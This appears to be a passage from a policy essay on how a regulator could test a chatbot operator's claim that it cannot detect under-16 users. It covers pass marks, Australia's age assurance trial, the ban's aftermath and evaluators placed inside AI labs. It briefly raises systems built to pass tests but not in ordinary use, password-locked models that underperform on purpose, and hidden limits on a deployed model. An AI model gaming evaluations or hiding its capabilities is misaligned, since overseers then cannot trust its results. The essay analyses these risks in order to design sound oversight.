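The regulator first has to express the claim as a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Both appear in *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a study for the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. The acceptable rates depend on what happens to a flagged user. Here, flagged users get the protective version until they pass an age check, which takes an adult about two minutes. The regulator therefore decides that a detector is good enough if it finds 60% of under-16s within four weeks of ordinary use and wrongly flags no more than 5% of everyone else in that time.

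If 400,000 of the 10 million users are under 16, such a detector would flag 240,000 of them and 480,000 older users, so only one flag in three would be correct. That is accurate enough to request an age check but not to close accounts.

Next, the regulator sets the sample and the decision rule. It recruits 400 users under 16, with 100 each aged 12, 13, 14 and 15, because a sample full of 12-year-olds would make the task look too easy. It also recruits 2,000 users aged 16 or over, in proportion to the ages of the operator's customers. The claim fails if any detector correctly flags at least 260 of the 400 while wrongly flagging at most 80 of the 2,000. A detector is unlikely to meet these limits by luck. One with a true detection rate of exactly 60% would flag 240 of the 400 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 9.8, so it would reach 260 only about 2% of the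 time. One with a true false alarm rate of 5% would stay at or below 80 false alarms also about 2% of the time.

The regulator must also name the comparison tasks now, or it could later pick whichever made the operator look worst. One candidate is the operator's advertising system, which uses the same conversations to find users aged 25 to 34, though those users, unlike children, usually have no reason to hide their age. A second could be the operator's check for people who falsely claim a student discount, since they also try to avoid detection. Both systems should run with only as many labelled examples as the age detector has, and with the same 5% limit on false alarms. The regulator decides that a gap of 15 percentage points will count as a shortfall. With 400 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than six or seven points, so the rule leaves some room for real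 differences in difficulty between the tasks.

The operator then hands over its effort records for all three tasks before the test begins, so it cannot adjust its account to fit the result.

### Running the test

Independent testers get three months and the participants' conversations from four weeks of use. They may fine-tune the operator's model and use as much computing power as the operator used for its advertising system. They work on separate development data and see the test sample only once. To check that their methods are strong enough, they first try to rebuild the advertising system with the same access, or to unlock a password-locked copy of the model.

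The regulator also offers a prize to outsiders, who never see the conversations. They submit a program, and the regulator runs it on a sealed computer and gives them only a score. A single detector exactly at the 60% limit has about a 2% chance of reaching 260 by luck. If five teams enter such detectors, the chance that at least one reaches 260 is about 11%, so a winning program has to pass again on a second sample.

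| Most under-16s found, out of 400 | Operator's comparison systems | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 260 or more, confirmed on a second sample | Any result | The claim fails, and the operator has six months to match the winning detector |
| 221 to 259 | Any result | Undecided; the regulator tests a fresh sample |
| 220 or fewer | Less than 15 points better | Exemption for twelve months, then a retest |
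| 220 or fewer | At least 15 points better | Exemption for six months, during which the operator must put an agreed amount of work into the problem |

An exemption should cover only the tasks the system failed. If the detectors find most 12- and 13-year-olds but few 15-year-olds, the operator should still have to use one for the younger children. The exemption should also have an expiry date, because an operator that can't do something in 2026 may be able to do it by 2027. The operator would then have to apply again to keep the exemption, instead of the regulator having to ask whether it is still justified.

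### Australia's trial of age checks

Australia's government commissioned a similar test before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect, to find out whether services could check ages without compromising privacy and security. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British firm that certifies age-checking products, ran the trial and published the results in August 2025.

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some check documents, some estimate age from a face or hand movements, and some infer it from other information about the user. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* describes field tests at 11 schools in five states and territories, with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants.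 It concludes that age checks "can be done" and that no substantial technological limitation prevents their use. But the testers did not try to establish whether each product worked as its vendor claimed.

In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the results for facial age estimation look less encouraging near the age limit. The trial's table combines results from six vendors' systems, which were set to admit people aged 16 or over.

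| True age | Tests | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |

Actual performance was somewhat worse than reported, because the testers left out two vendors whose systems did consistently badly. The report's figures for wrongful rejections are also inconsistent. The text gives 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, but the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%.

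The systems admitted 73% of the 15-year-olds, so they tended to overestimate these children's ages. If their errors were equally likely in either direction, they would have admitted fewer than half. A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one, because a vendor can recalibrate the system or an operator can raise the age limit. The testers recommend admitting people who look at least 19 or 20, refusing those who look younger than about 12, and sending everyone in between for a second check, such as an identity document. Since the average error was two to three years, most teenagers would need the second check.

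A government could therefore correctly cite the trial as proof that age checks work, and a platform could just as correctly cite it as proof that a face scan cannot tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The testers left the acceptable error rate to policymakers, so the trial had no pass mark and could not settle whether the technology was good enough.

The trial offers even less evidence about chatbots, which would have to infer age from what users write. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) covers nine vendors of age inference, but the testers only reviewed documents and interviewed the vendors. One of their criteria was "Accuracy (as claimed)". They rate one of their examples, inferring from a child's slang that the child is probably under 12, as low confidence.

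Critics accused the firm of presenting its findings too favourably. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, pointed to significant gaps and margins of error. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* records that a member of the trial's advisory board resigned in August 2025 over the trial's preliminary report and press release. The firm had found no substantial difference in outcomes for Indigenous Australians. But Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial data and found age estimation less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background.

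### After the ban took effect

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of that month, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. But many children have several accounts, some of them unused. In a survey three months after the rule took effect, eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen only from 52.4% to 42.1%. A British study put the share of 12- to 15-year-olds still using social media at 85%, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026).

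Among parents whose child had kept an account, 67% said that the platform had not yet asked the child to prove his or her age, so the limits of face scans were not the main reason children kept their accounts. At least one platform invited users who had given an age under 16 to take a check that could raise their recorded age. Some platforms let children repeat the same check ten times or more, although vendors generally recommend at most five attempts. At the trial's error rates, a 13-year-old has a 38% chance of passing a single check and, if attempts were independent, a 91% chance of passing at least once in five. The real figure for five attempts is probably lower because each check scans the same face, but repeated attempts could still make a mediocre check almost useless.

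eSafety also reports that some platforms already had models for inferring age but chose not to use them to comply with the law. These platforms would struggle to argue that they had no means of finding under-16s, though their models may not have been accurate around the age of 16. Others did use such models. Meta scans posts and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades, and said in August 2026 that it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reports. Meta would prefer a single age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. Apple already offers one, but eSafety found that some platforms that had long asked app stores to do more had not adopted it.

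None of this has yet established a breach. To win a penalty in court, the regulator must prove what steps each platform could have taken, how well they would have worked and what they would have cost. In March it was investigating five services: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The communications minister said in October that she expected court cases against all five, but none had begun by then. The government had meanwhile proposed doubling the maximum penalties and letting the regulator compel companies to provide evidence of their measures, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*. In November the High Court heard challenges to the law, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

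### Why the official test is not enough

Australia's trial measured what the technology could do, but the failures came from how platforms used it. Only tests in ordinary use can reveal such failures. These tests are also the best protection against deliberate cheating, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads. Both models had passed the official laboratory test, but on the road they emitted far too much nitrogen oxides, one of them up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software fix. California's regulator then changed the laboratory test to repeat one part many times, and saw emissions rise as the test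 went on. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected official tests, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during them. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

An operator that claims incapability wants its own detector to fail, so the regulator should not rely on that detector alone. Once the regulator has rejected the claim and required a detector, the incentive reverses. Like Volkswagen, which cheated to pass emissions tests, the operator then has an incentive to do well in the test and save money, or keep more users, the rest of the time.

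To check how well the detector works in ordinary use, the chatbot regulator could recruit 100 under-16s who already use the service with a false adult age, with their parents' consent, before the detector starts running. Some months later, on a date the operator does not know, the regulator would ask them whether the chatbot had requested an age check. If the detector found 70% of under-16s in the official test, it should have flagged about 70 of the 100. If it flagged only 40, that would be more than six standard deviations below the expected number. There could be an innocent reason, such as these teenagers using the chatbot less than those in the official test, so the regulator should compare users with similar amounts of conversation.

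The operator must not know who the 100 are, or it could make the detector work only for them, much as Meta removed the scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find.

### Objections to compulsory tests

Companies will object that tests expose trade secrets. The regulator can address most of this objection by publishing the claim, the pass mark and the result while keeping the model and the company's records confidential. Australia's regulator already works this way. It published the total number of accounts that platforms had removed but withheld each platform's figures.

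Every copy of a model's weights outside the company is another copy that someone could steal, a risk that is more serious for some models than for others. Testers can instead work on the operator's premises or through a restricted service, though that gives the operator more chance to watch and interfere. The regulator should also publish overall error rates but not examples of what a detector misses, because those examples would teach children how to avoid it.

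The cost per user depends heavily on the size of the operator. If each of the 2,400 participants receives $50 and the testers need 15 person-months at $20,000 each, the test costs $420,000. That is about four cents per user for an operator with 10 million users, but $21 per user for one with 20,000. A regulator could test a large operator first and let small ones rely on the result. It should save full tests for claims where the possible harm justifies the expense.

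Most regulators also lack the staff to fine-tune a model or judge whether someone else has done it well. They can hire specialists, as Australia did, but they then need to know enough to write the contract. A pass mark set in advance helps, because checking whether a program found 260 children takes much less skill than building the program.

Privacy is harder to protect. The testers need real conversations from children, and a detector that works would have to read everyone's. Consent and a sealed computer protect the participants, but not the millions of users whose conversations the operator would scan afterwards. A test can show only whether finding under-16s is possible, so legislators have to decide whether it is worth that intrusion. Regulators can also accidentally cause companies to collect unnecessary data. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that some vendors, lacking specific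 guidance, were building tools that would let authorities retrace how individuals had proved their age. A regulator should therefore state which records it wants and when the company must delete them.

A shortage of data may also make an honest company fail. *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, identifies access to training and testing data as a main problem for facial age estimation. If the test shows that a detector needs more examples of children's writing than any company can lawfully obtain, a penalty would not fix the problem.

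Finally, compulsory tests could discourage companies from admitting limits. If an admission leads to months of inspection, companies will say nothing, and the public will know less about what systems cannot do. The regulator can reduce this risk by deciding whom to test based on the duties companies have failed to meet, whether or not they have admitted a limit. It can also promise not to penalise a company whose claim turns out to be wrong if the company reported the limit promptly and its records show a serious attempt. Penalties would then apply to companies that knew their claim was false or had never tried. Companies would still have to undergo inspection, so the promise would not entirely remove the incentive to keep quiet.

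### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Some developers have proposed more permanent scrutiny of frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside laboratories. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

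Anthropic had already published a more detailed scheme for outside evaluators in June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Each frontier developer would engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access to models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Paying an evaluator directly would create such a tie, so the money should come through a regulator or a common fund.

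A resident evaluator could see things that a visiting tester would miss, such as a team abandoning a promising safeguard or the message refusing that team more computing power. The evaluator could also compare the public product with the unmodified model at any time. Hidden limits like those on Claude Fable 5 would be much harder to keep from someone with access to the operator's logs.

Working beside the same engineers for years could also make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass them. A partial remedy comes from nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and normally moves them after at most seven years. An evaluator at an AI laboratory would similarly need an outside employer, a fixed term, and the right to report findings without the laboratory's approval.

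These proposals apply only to developers of frontier models. A betting company or a small chatbot operator would have no resident evaluator, and a review of a frontier developer's risk reports would not have to cover whether its chatbot can recognise a 14-year-old user.
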